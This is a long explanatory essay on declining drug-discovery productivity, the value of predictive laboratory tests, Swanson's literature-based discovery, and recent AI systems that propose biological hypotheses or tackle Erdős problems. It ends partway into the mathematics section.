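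The 2012 paper gave four explanations, which Scannell discussed again with Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. The "better than the Beatles" problem is that a new drug has to improve on all the old ones, most of which are now cheap and which doctors are happy to keep prescribing. The "cautious regulator" has demanded more evidence since the thalidomide disaster led to a stricter US law in 1962, and rarely drops a requirement. "Throw money at it" is the habit of answering every difficulty with more staff and a bigger budget. The "basic research–brute force bias" is a tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening raise the odds that a molecule will be safe and effective in people.

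Only the last explanation concerns the value of extra experiments. If strict regulators and effective older drugs caused most of the decline, the decline might have been even worse without mass screening. The trend alone therefore can't show that the extra tests were wasted.

The failure rate in clinical trials is better evidence. If screening had made companies better at picking compounds, a larger share of them should have succeeded in patients. But Scannell and Bosley report that drugs were more likely to fail in clinical development than in the 1970s. This comparison is also imperfect, because drugs now have to meet a stricter standard in trials and companies have moved on to diseases that are harder to treat.

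### The trend since 2010

The decline stopped around the time Scannell and his co-authors described it. Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020), in *Journal Club*, call 2010 an apparent turning point. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has since "bumped around flat".

The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, a little more than double the 20 it approved in 2005, according to the research contractor Charles River. The number of drugs in development grew faster, almost quadrupling from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*. It then fell to 22,940 at the start of 2026, partly because the data firm Citeline changed how it collects its figures.

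Costs have continued to rise at the largest companies. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts the average cost of taking a late-stage drug from discovery to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. US consumer prices rose by nearly half in that time, so the real increase was about 50%. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap*, a 2024 review of the 200 largest firms, estimates a higher cost of over $3.5 billion per novel drug. It finds that efficiency has recently stabilised but the industry's difficulties remain.

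The return that Deloitte projects on investment in late-stage drugs rose from 1.2% in 2022 to 7.0% in 2025. Without GLP-1 therapies, the new drugs for obesity and diabetes, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%. These returns are a weak measure of discovery because they also depend on prices and market size.

### Why a better test can beat a larger screen

Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate compounds, of which 10 would work in patients. Its laboratory test passes 80% of those 10 and 10% of the other 990. That makes 8 compounds that would work and 99 that wouldn't, so only 7.5% of the 107 that pass would work in patients.

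If the company doubles the number of candidates to 2,000, 16 good and 198 bad compounds pass, and the share of good ones is still 7.5%. If it instead improves the test so that half as many bad compounds pass, the share rises to about 14%. The larger screen finds eight more good compounds, but the company can identify them only by testing all 214 in people. A company that can afford ten clinical programmes should expect 0.75 successes from the original test, 0.75 from the larger screen and 1.4 from the better test.

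This example slightly understates the value of large screens, because a company that tests more compounds can also raise the pass mark. Scannell and Bosley allow for this in their model. They give each compound a score in the laboratory test and a true value in patients, both normally distributed. The correlation between the two, *ρ*, measures the test's predictive validity.

Over much of the range examined, raising *ρ* by 0.1 improved decisions more than testing ten times as many compounds. In some cases it could make up for a hundredfold difference in the number tested. Many people in the industry would regard a change of 0.1 as too small to notice.

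Their assumptions make it possible to calculate the chance that a compound just at the pass mark works in patients:

chance = 1 − Φ((*r* − *ρy*)/√(1 − *ρ*²))

where *y* is the pass mark, *r* is the true value a successful drug needs, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that one compound in 100 would work, so *r* is 2.33, and that the company at first keeps only the best-scoring compound in every 10,000. With ten times as many compounds, it can keep the best in every 100,000.

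| Predictive validity (*ρ*) | Original screen | 10 times as many compounds | 100 times as many | Original screen, *ρ* raised by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 41% | 52% | 45% |

Slightly improving a poor test helps more than making the screen a hundred times larger. Once the test is fairly good, the larger screen helps more and is worth paying for. Scannell and Bosley recommend improving the test first.

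Companies can't easily fix a weak test by adding more weak tests. In one set of simulations, a tenth of all compounds were good and each test passed the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 required 14 compounds for each good one it found. Two tests in a row with correlations of 0.7 required 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 required 70. Despite this extra screening, the share of passing compounds that were good was lower than with the single test. A second test can even make decisions worse if it mostly repeats the first one's mistakes.

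### Where the good tests went

Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average test has become less predictive over time because good tests become redundant. If a test predicts well what will happen in patients, companies use it to find effective drugs, and the disease stops being an attractive subject for research. Companies then move on to diseases for which they have only poor tests.

Older methods of drug discovery were slow but often quite predictive. When James Black developed the first beta-blockers for angina in the 1960s, he tested compounds on living tissue (pieces of guinea pig heart, as Scannell remembers it). In the early 1970s, Black's team worked on drugs to reduce stomach acid. Scannell told Lubroth that the team measured acid production, side effects and how the body handled the drug, all in the same animals. Each round of tests was expensive and covered few compounds, but it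 gave the team most of the information they needed.

By the 1990s, companies usually began with a single protein and looked for the compounds that bound to it most tightly. This was much faster, but early on they often ended up with potent compounds that behaved badly in the body, and by then it was too late to fix them. The method also can't find a drug like metformin, the common diabetes medicine, whose mechanism researchers still dispute.

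Nobody has measured this decline in predictive validity directly. Measuring a test's validity properly would require giving patients a large and varied set of compounds, including many the test had rejected, which would be unethical. Scannell and Bosley therefore call their account a hypothesis. Scannell also has some interest in the conclusion, since he used to run a consultancy that assessed such tests. Still, about 90% of drugs that enter trials fail, and presumably nearly all of those had looked good in cells and animals.

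Scannell says he has never met anyone in the industry who prefers a bad test to a good one, but the company that pays for a better test may not profit from it. Once the company publishes early clinical results, competitors learn which protein it is targeting and can make their own drugs against that protein without having paid for the test. Academics have little reason to do the work either, because checking whether a sick mouse responds to known drugs as people do is slow and rarely leads to a famous paper. Company researchers hesitate to call their own tests poor, since managers might cancel their projects.

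A company that picks a quick, misleading test over a slower, better one is choosing its questions badly. But for many brain diseases, no good test exists, so researchers would first have to develop one.

### At this rate, 170 years

Companies also choose which proteins to target. Vasan and colleagues examined clinical trial records and found that trials had covered 22% of the 10,648 human proteins listed as druggable, meaning that a drug could probably bind to them and change what they do. They estimate that testing all of these proteins would take 170 years if present habits continue.

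The 170-year estimate is very sensitive to the assumed rate. With about 8,300 druggable proteins remaining, it implies roughly 49 new targets a year. Vasan and colleagues count 662 new targets between 2011 and 2020, or 66 a year, which would shorten the estimate to about 125 years. Elsewhere they put the recent rate at 24 a year, which would lengthen it to almost 350. The safest conclusion is that targeting all the remaining proteins would take more than a century.

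It's also unclear whether they're all worth testing. A protein can be druggable without having much to do with any disease, and a familiar protein is less risky for a company that may spend a billion dollars on trials. But Deloitte finds that drugs with new mechanisms make up only 28% of companies' late-stage projects and 53% of their forecast revenue. The forecasts may be too optimistic, but they suggest that small rewards aren't the reason companies avoid new targets.

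Vasan and colleagues simulated ten years of drug development under different ways of choosing proteins to test, with the same number of choices each year. Current habits reached 1,121 proteins. A strategy that favoured untested proteins physically interacting with known targets reached 4,055, over three times as many. The simulation counted the proteins tried but did not estimate how many of the resulting drugs would help patients.

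On average, 16 years pass between a protein's discovery and its first appearance as a target in a trial. The first approval comes about six years later. Better choices could shorten the first period a great deal, but the trials themselves take up much of the second.

### How long clinical trials take

Phase 1 trials check safety and dosage in a small number of people. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, usually in 25 to 100 patients, and phase 3 trials compare it with other treatments in several hundred or more. Phase 4 trials follow a drug already in use, often in thousands of patients.

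The economists Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen estimated in 2016 how long each stage takes and what it costs. The cost figures are averages for each drug that enters the stage, in 2013 dollars.

| Stage | Months until the next stage | Cost per drug | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 19.8 | $25 million | 59.5% |
| Phase 2 | 30.3 | $59 million | 35.5% |
| Phase 3 | 30.7 | $255 million | 62.0% |
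| FDA review | 16.0 | not included | 90.4% |

The whole sequence takes about eight years. Vasan and colleagues also found that drugs were approved an average of about three years after their first completed phase 3 trial, though companies often have other phase 3 trials to finish in that time.

A drug that enters phase 1 has a 12% chance of approval, found by multiplying the shares. For each approval, a company therefore needs to start about 8.5 drugs and spend about $965 million on trials. If better laboratory tests doubled the share of drugs that pass phase 2, the cost would fall to about $710 million, because the company would run fewer early trials per approval. But a successful drug would still take eight years to get through trials and review.

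Part of this time is biological, since some diseases take years to worsen. Much of the rest is spent recruiting patients, agreeing on the plan with regulators, raising money and deciding what to do next. Deloitte reports that phase 3 trials took 12% longer in 2024, and attributes rising costs partly to more complicated designs and to companies competing for the same patients.

The Covid-19 vaccines show how much time organisation can save. Pfizer and BioNTech gave their first volunteers a dose in the spring of 2020, enrolled over 40,000 people in their main trial, and had emergency authorisation in the US that December. They had ample money and eager volunteers, and regulators gave them priority. Covid-19 was also so common that enough people in the placebo group fell ill within months, which organisation could not make happen in a trial for a disease like Alzheimer's.

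### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs and usually kills patients within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein, TNIK, and to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks it. The company says it took 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a compound ready for the final safety tests in animals, and that it made fewer than 80 molecules in that time.

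Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, compare those 18 months with the usual five to six years, a speed-up of more than threefold. The comparison relies on the company's own report about its best-known project. The same review cites industry estimates that AI makes this early part of drug research only 1.3 to 2 times as efficient. These estimates are probably a better guide to the average project.

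After that, the project moved at a fairly ordinary pace. Insilico chose its compound by early 2021 and first dosed a volunteer that November. Patients began treatment in the phase 2a trial, a small, early phase 2 trial, around the middle of 2023, and Insilico announced the main results in November 2024. Each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks, but the trial lasted about 17 months because patients joined gradually.

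The trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who had received what. The trial mainly tested safety. At least one adverse event occurred in 71% of patients on placebo and between 72% and 83% of those on the drug. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

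The trial also measured how much air patients could forcefully breathe out after a full breath. This volume normally shrinks as the disease progresses. In the 18 patients on the highest dose it rose by 98 ml on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 186 ml. In the 17 on placebo it fell by 20 ml, with an interval from a loss of 116 ml to a gain of 76 ml.

The result is encouraging because improvement is unusual in this disease, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. The difference between the two groups is about 119 ml, and combining their intervals gives a range of roughly −10 to +250 ml, which includes zero. The highest dose was also one of three tested, which made it more likely that at least one would look good by chance.

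To have a 90% chance of detecting a true benefit of 100 ml, a trial needs about 80 patients per group, or about 320 if the benefit is 50 ml. Those figures assume that patients vary as much as they did in this trial. The trial also needs to be longer, because 12 weeks can't show whether the benefit lasts. The main trials of nintedanib and pirfenidone, two older drugs for the same disease, lasted a year and enrolled 1,066 and 555 patients respectively.

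### Other drugs designed or chosen with AI

In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many drugs that companies had discovered with AI succeeded in clinical trials. Of the 24 that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded, close to the usual rate, but ten drugs are too few to tell a real improvement from luck.

Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body. Phase 2 is the first serious test of whether blocking the chosen protein helps against the disease. So AI may already be improving the design of molecules more than the choice of what to treat with them. One would expect this if the programs learn from good chemistry data and poor disease data. Scannell warned Lubroth that AI trained on misleading biological tests will only produce wrong answers faster, though he is enthusiastic about companies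 that begin with patient data.

Individual failures fit this pattern. BenevolentAI's eczema cream, BEN-2293, was safe in a 2023 phase 2a trial but did not relieve itching or inflammation better than a placebo. Recursion chose REC-994, an existing molecule, for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after its software analysed images of cells. Early signs of benefit in phase 2 faded with longer treatment, and the company dropped the drug in 2025.

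The most advanced success is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. Takeda reported at the end of 2025 that the drug had met its main goals in phase 3 trials. Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger designed it with both physics simulations and machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI-designed drug depends partly on the definition. It blocks TYK2, a protein that an approved psoriasis drug already targeted. Its designers therefore knew that blocking TYK2 worked in patients, and could use the computer for what it does best, finding a better molecule.

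## Connecting published facts: from fish oil to hypotheses proposed by AI

In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed a treatment for a circulatory disease using only papers that other people had published.

People with Raynaud's syndrome lose circulation in their fingers and toes when they get cold, because the small blood vessels narrow sharply. A few papers reported that these patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. Other papers reported that dietary fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *Medical literature as a potential source of new knowledge* (Swanson, 1990) describes such sets of papers as linked by their arguments, although neither set cites the other. Nobody had published the obvious conclusion that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

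Swanson called conclusions like this "undiscovered public knowledge". If there are many of them, science has too few people connecting published facts, and a machine that has processed all the published literature should be able to make the missing connections.

### The A-B-C method

In *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, Bekhuis (2006) explains Swanson's method, which looks for anything (B) that connects a disease (C) with a possible remedy (A). The researcher searches for papers about C and papers about A, lists the terms that appear in the titles of both sets, and checks that no paper already links A with C. An expert then decides which of the shared terms suggest a real connection.

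In 1988 Swanson used the method to link migraine with a lack of magnesium, through eleven Bs. One was that magnesium limits the flow of calcium into cells, as some migraine drugs do. The pharmacologist Burton Altura had already suggested in 1985 that magnesium might work against migraine for this reason, so the papers on magnesium and the papers on migraine weren't completely separate. Swanson showed that many other links supported the same idea.

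Accounts differ on how he got to fish oil. According to *EpiphaNet*, he started with Raynaud's, found the reports about blood, and searched the papers on blood until he came to fish oil. But *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* states that he did not use this kind of open search in either case. If he had both Raynaud's and fish oil in mind from the start, the method only helped him check a guess, which is much easier than finding one.

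The difference matters because an open search produces a very long list. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything connected to Raynaud's by the number of shared links, fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium came 166th for migraine. A more refined measure put them even lower, at 1,512th and 458th. The lists included connections that doctors already knew, and an expert could dismiss many others at a glance. Still, a 32-patient trial of each of the 1,024 candidates above fish oil in the first ranking would have required almost 33,000 patients.

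### What the trials found

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah, of Albany Medical College, tested fish oil on 32 patients with Raynaud's and published the full results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned each patient to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. They then exposed the patients to cold and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 to 46 minutes after six weeks. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease, such as scleroderma, did not benefit.

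Swanson (1989) presented the trial as support for his method in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, but the support is rather weak. Among the patients with no underlying disease, the team could no longer provoke an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. The published *p*-value is 0.05, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups, gives about 0.16.

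The Albany team may also have had the idea without Swanson. Kremer had already tried fish oil on patients with rheumatoid arthritis, and the paper justifies the trial mainly by the oil's effect on blood vessels that are short of oxygen. Much of the evidence that fish oil thins the blood dated only from the early 1980s. So the discovery probably lagged the evidence by only a few years, and somebody would likely have tried fish oil soon.

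The evidence on magnesium is mixed. *Low brain magnesium in migraine* (1989) reports that patients had low levels of magnesium in the brain during an attack, which fits Swanson's idea. A small trial of 20 women, *Magnesium prophylaxis of menstrual migraine* (1991), was favourable. Two larger trials in 1996 then disagreed:

| Trial | Patients | Magnesium group | Placebo group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* (1996) | 81 | 41.6% fewer attacks | 15.8% fewer attacks |
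| *Magnesium in the prophylaxis of migraine* (1996) | 69 | 10 of 35 responded | 10 of 34 responded |

The trials used different doses and different measures of success. The second trial's investigators planned for 150 patients but stopped early because they saw no benefit. With groups that small, they could not rule out that magnesium raised the response rate by as much as 20 percentage points. In 2012 an American neurologists' guideline rated magnesium "probably effective", but *Effects of Intravenous and Oral Magnesium on Reducing Migraine* (2016) still described the earlier findings as equivocal.

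Swanson worked out both ideas within about two years. Testing them took four trials, 202 patients and most of a decade, and doctors were still unsure about one of the ideas.

### Why the method did not spread

Swanson and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, Arrowsmith, that automated part of the search. According to The Scientist's *Program Uncovers Hidden Connections in the Literature*, information scientists praised the work, but biomedical researchers were slow to adopt it.

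Two sets of papers can share words for uninteresting reasons, such as both being about medicine, so people had to compile by hand a list of several thousand words for Arrowsmith to ignore. Other groups built similar programs, one of which found four new diseases that thalidomide might treat, including chronic hepatitis C.

Bekhuis points out that developers usually tested a new program by seeing whether it could rediscover Swanson's findings. Twenty years after the fish-oil paper, they had few other confirmed examples. This could mean that few such connections exist, or that hardly anybody was testing the ones the programs found.

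### How few facts anyone combines

Rodriguez-Esteban (2022), in *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research*, tried to measure how often scientists make connections of this kind. He used a database of published links between genes, diseases and chemical compounds. For example, one paper linked the solvent isopropanol to the gene NQO1, another linked NQO1 to kidney disease, and a third later linked isopropanol to kidney disease.

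The database contained 6,261,706 pairs of facts that someone could have combined in this way. Within five years, only 0.25% of them, about 16,000 pairs, had led to a published third link. In a second dataset of 17 million pairs, the share was 0.26%.

Most of the other 99.75% of pairs are probably dead ends rather than missed discoveries, since two things that affect the same gene need not affect each other. Some may also be failures that nobody published, as with the network of molecules. A third link that appeared after the first two did not necessarily come from combining them.

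Rodriguez-Esteban also counted how many citations separated the two original papers. Within five years, 0.47% of pairs two citations apart led to a new link, compared with 0.18% of pairs five citations apart. The difference disappeared when he shuffled the papers at random within the network. So scientists are more likely to connect facts from their own part of the literature, as Swanson suspected.

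Some of that preference is reasonable, because papers close together are more likely to be about related things. But if none of it were, and scientists could learn to combine all pairs as readily as those two steps apart, the overall rate would rise from 0.25% to 0.47%. That would be a large gain for biomedicine, though far smaller than one might expect from the millions of unused pairs, and it would require nearly twice as many experiments.

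### Patel's question about language models

Language models are trained on literature from many fields, so the AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorised most of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two symptoms had a common cause and see a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) recalls an earlier joke that the models probably had made such connections, but nobody had asked for them. By 2025 this seemed less clear, and Patel said he had not heard a good answer to his question.

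In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern suggests that language models, unlike people, can't learn from experience after training and do nothing between requests, when a person's mind would wander and sometimes hit on an idea. He proposes a background process that repeatedly picks two concepts at random, has one model look for a connection, and has another discard bad connections. The good ones go back into the system's memory to be combined further. Most pairs would yield nothing, so the process would use a lot of computing for each real insight.

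The software engineer Sean Goedecke had been trying to build something similar. He found that simply asking a model to connect two random ideas did not work very well, at least with the models of early 2025.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, blames the way companies train models. In a report on Slashdot, he argues that this training produces "overly compliant helpers" that fill the gaps between known facts but don't question those facts. This may explain why models haven't overturned a theory, but it's a poor answer to Patel, because Swanson also filled a gap between known facts.

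Others reply that people are also bad at connecting known facts. Millions looked at accurate world maps without proposing that the continents had moved.

I think a bigger problem is the number of possible pairs. The US National Library of Medicine's standard vocabulary has over a million biomedical concepts, which make about 500 billion pairs. A model could go through them all, given enough computers. But if the model that checks the results wrongly accepts one pair in a million, it will leave 500,000 false leads, and a laboratory that tests 250 a year would need 2,000 years to test them all. So random daydreaming would produce far more ideas than anyone could test, unless the checking were extremely good.

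Starting from a particular problem makes the list much shorter, and the systems that have since had some success in biology all work this way. Somebody gives them a goal. (In mathematics, where a computer can check many of the answers, models have produced new results by the hundred.)

### Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist, built on its Gemini models, uses several AI agents. Some propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and others run a tournament that compares them in pairs. The system then refines the winners. Google released a preprint in February 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

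In one project, Google's researchers used an AI system to look for existing drugs that might treat cancers they were not designed for. Six cancer specialists reviewed 78 of the system's written proposals. For acute myeloid leukaemia, the experts chose five drugs to test on cells in a dish, and three of them inhibited the cells. There was already evidence that some of these drugs worked against leukaemia, so the team also tested three compounds without such evidence, and one of them, KIRA6, inhibited the cells.

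*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) stresses that people decided which proposals received laboratory time. The results therefore reflect the judgement of both the system and the experts, and can't show how well the system would have done alone.

Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, used Co-Scientist to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to liver failure. He asked it to concentrate on the chemical marks that control which genes are active. It suggested three kinds of drug, and Peltz chose two more targets from the literature. He tested all five on small clumps of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Two of the system's three suggestions reduced the scarring, but neither of his did.

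This experiment is better than most because it compares the system's choices with an expert's, but there were only five choices in all. If two of the five were bound to work and the system had picked its three at random, it would have had a 30% chance of picking both. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, also told *New Scientist* that drugs of these kinds were already well known to reduce scarring.

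The third case became the most famous. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying why certain pieces of DNA turn up in many species of bacteria, although the viruses that carry them usually infect only one or a few. They had found the answer but had not published it. These pieces of DNA make their own protein shell and attach it to tails taken from different viruses, and the tail determines which species they can enter.

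Penadés gave Co-Scientist the question and some background. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and the top one matched his Imperial team's unpublished result. The team had done its experiments before it asked, although Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, writes that researchers "later independently confirmed" the mechanism.

The dispute is about how much the system had to work out. The material it received included a 2023 paper by the same team, which showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses to spread. The system still had to suggest that the tails come from viruses of several species. Penadés told *New Scientist* that all the information was already in print and that the system had put it together.

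That makes the case a good example of what Swanson had in mind. I don't think it makes the result worthless, because specialists had all the same information and took much longer to find the answer. But they also had to notice that there was something to explain, while Co-Scientist was given a well-posed question by people who knew it had an answer. We also can't tell how often Co-Scientist gives confident wrong answers to such questions, since a failed demonstration would have attracted much less attention.

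### FutureHouse's Robin

Robin takes on more of the steps. Its developers chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which slowly destroys central vision. Robin read the literature and suggested helping the cells behind the retina clear away waste. It then listed and ranked drugs that might do this.

FutureHouse's scientists tested ten of them on cells in the first round. Robin analysed the results, picked out a compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK, and suggested related drugs for a second round. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma. Jedlička reports that a second candidate, KL001, also gave encouraging results in cells.

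Ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor, was a plausible candidate because researchers had already discussed this class of drugs for other retinal diseases, including the wet form of macular degeneration. Using one to help cells clear waste in the dry form seems to have been new, and nobody yet knows whether it helps patients.

Jedlička also reports the developers' estimate that Robin took about 30 minutes to analyse several hundred papers, which would have taken a person 294 hours, so it read almost 600 times as fast. FutureHouse has said that the whole project took about two and a half months, or 11 weeks. If one person had done the reading, it would have added a little over seven working weeks. The faster reading therefore made the project only about 1.7 times as fast, because it did not shorten the laboratory work. Robin's help with analysing the experimental results would have raised this figure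 somewhat.

### Laboratories run by a model

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks went further and let a model choose the experiments in a robotic laboratory. The companies set the goal of lowering the cost of making proteins with the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. The recipe has many ingredients, and changing one often alters the effect of the others.

GPT-5 designed batches of recipes, the robots mixed and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. Software rejected any design the robots couldn't carry out. Over six rounds, the system tested about 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the cost of the test protein had fallen by 40%, from the previous best of $698 a gram to $422. People still prepared the chemicals, loaded the machines and monitored the process.

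The companies demonstrated the saving with only one protein, and other proteins may need different recipes. It's also hard to know how much the model contributed, since 36,000 tests would probably have improved the recipe however they were chosen. A fair comparison would run the same number of tests on the same robots, with the tests chosen by one of the statistical programs that chemists have long used for this job.

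ChemAgents, a robotic chemist that Jedlička describes, worked on a smaller scale. It used a language model to search for a catalyst containing five metals and chose a composition after analysing 100 automated experiments.

### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in "Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system". A group in Copenhagen responded that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The New York Times covered the disagreement in "Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?" (September 2026).

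If the group is right, people had already decided that this system was worth studying, which would have been the hardest part of the discovery to automate. Claude could still have contributed something important, such as an explanation the group had missed. Finding out would require comparing what Claude proposed before and after it saw the group's findings.

This problem will probably become common. Scientists now routinely discuss unpublished work with models, so checking who published an idea first no longer shows what the model added.

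### What held each project back

| Project | Who chose the goal | Ideas generated | Ideas tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | Google's researchers | 78 proposals reviewed, for several cancers | 8 compounds | 4 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | Peltz | 3 kinds of drug | All 3 | 2 reduced scarring in liver tissue |
| Co-Scientist, gene transfer | Penadés's team | 5 hypotheses | 1, before the system proposed it | Matched |
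| Robin | FutureHouse | A ranked list of drugs | 10 in the first round, then more | Ripasudil and KL001 worked in cells |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | OpenAI and Ginkgo | About 36,000 recipes | The same 36,000 | Cost fell by 40% |

People set the goal in all five projects, so none of them shows whether a model can pick a good problem that nobody has asked about. Picking such a problem was the missing step in the case of magnesium diboride.

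In the gene-transfer case, the limit seems to have been finding the right hypothesis. The Imperial team had the equipment and the staff, and a good guess at the start could have saved it years. The team would still have needed experiments to find out which of the five hypotheses was right.

The drug projects had plenty of ideas. Half the compounds tested against leukaemia worked in cells, so some of the untested proposals probably would too. But a compound that works in cells is very likely to fail in patients, and Co-Scientist and Robin did not shorten clinical trials. Macular degeneration, for instance, progresses over years, so trials of treatments for it are slow. One good trial, or a laboratory test that predicted its outcome, would help these projects more than another hundred suggestions.

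In the Ginkgo project, the main limit was how many recipes could be tested. The model could have designed millions of recipes as easily as 36,000, but the robots could have mixed only a small fraction of them.

In several papers from 2026, researchers expect this to become the general pattern. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that as ideas become very easy to generate, the backlog will move to the laboratory. Their warning is worth taking seriously because they work at Google DeepMind, which has an incentive to promote its systems' ideas. They also explain why mining existing data can't replace experiments. Hospital records, for example, can show that patients who take a drug do better, but can't easily show that the drug is the reason.

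AI might even make some trials harder to run. Tomašev and colleagues point out that if models get better at matching treatments to narrow groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from.

DeBardeleben considers the objection to this view that choosing among ideas is also a kind of reasoning, so better models should get better at it and laboratories would waste fewer tests. He replies that a model still cannot know the result of a measurement that nobody has made. That's true, but it leaves open how many measurements a better choice could save.

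An adapted version of Scannell and Bosley's model of drug screening gives a rough estimate of the value of a system's top-ranked idea. Let *ρ* now be the correlation between the system's ranking of ideas and their true value. If the system generates *n* ideas and the laboratory tests only the top one, that idea's expected value is *ρ* × *E*(*n*) standard deviations above the average, where *E*(*n*) is the average maximum of *n* draws.

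| Ideas generated | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 |

Doubling the accuracy of the ranking helps about as much as generating a hundred times as many ideas. So even if AI makes ideas almost effortless to generate, the gain will be modest unless it also gets better at judging them.

At the moment AI isn't very good at ranking hypotheses. DeBardeleben describes a benchmark in which the best ranking method beat a language model acting as judge, but was still far from reliable. The hypotheses came from published work, so ranking new ones may be harder. He also worries that systems will propose many plausible projects that all depend on the same mistaken assumption. Astronomers relied on such an assumption when they looked for planets with orbits of many years. He suggests reserving some laboratory time for experiments that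 could prove the shared assumption wrong.

Generating ideas for longer doesn't necessarily help with this. DeBardeleben cites an experiment in which a system added to a network of concepts for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, it was still finding new links, but the new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point. This result is discouraging for Gwern's proposal, but it comes from a single system, and fresh starting points might solve the problem.

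Models also learn mostly from successes, because scientists rarely publish failures. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) describes a model that chemists trained on old laboratory records, including failed attempts to make crystals. The conditions it recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those chosen by experienced people. A laboratory that published its failures would therefore help scientists choose better experiments, without having to run any more itself.

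Some of this unpublished material may contain discoveries as well as warnings. Ding describes a group that used machine learning to search about 22,000 old mass spectrometry records, which show what molecules a sample contains. The group found reactions that the chemists who made the records had not noticed, and confirmed some of them with new experiments.

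## Mathematics: what happens when no laboratory is needed

In the Ginkgo project, a model could design far more recipes than the robots could mix. Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, because they need little more than paper, computers and each other's work. Mathematics therefore shows what a large increase in cognitive work can do by itself, and AI companies have supplied such an increase since late 2025.

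### Erdős problems and Lean

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, began cataloguing them on a website in 2023. The site lists 1,217, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI.

Problem 1, which Erdős dated to 1931, is about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of *n* numbers the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. A schoolchild can understand the question, but it stayed open for 95 years.

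Checking an answer to such a question can be slow because mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language and leave out many small steps. A referee may need months to work through a long proof. Lean is a programming language for writing out every step of a proof, so that a computer can check that each follows from the ones before.

A proof that passes a computer check is almost certainly valid, but only for the statement somebody typed in. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone forgets to type "above 2", the statement becomes false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. A computer could then disprove the mistyped statement in a moment, but the result would have no bearing on the real conjecture.

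### From forgotten papers to new proofs

In October 2025, OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Olson (2025) explains in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had only found answers already on the internet. On Bloom's website, "open" meant that Bloom did not know of a solution. He called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to *AI and Math State of the Art*.

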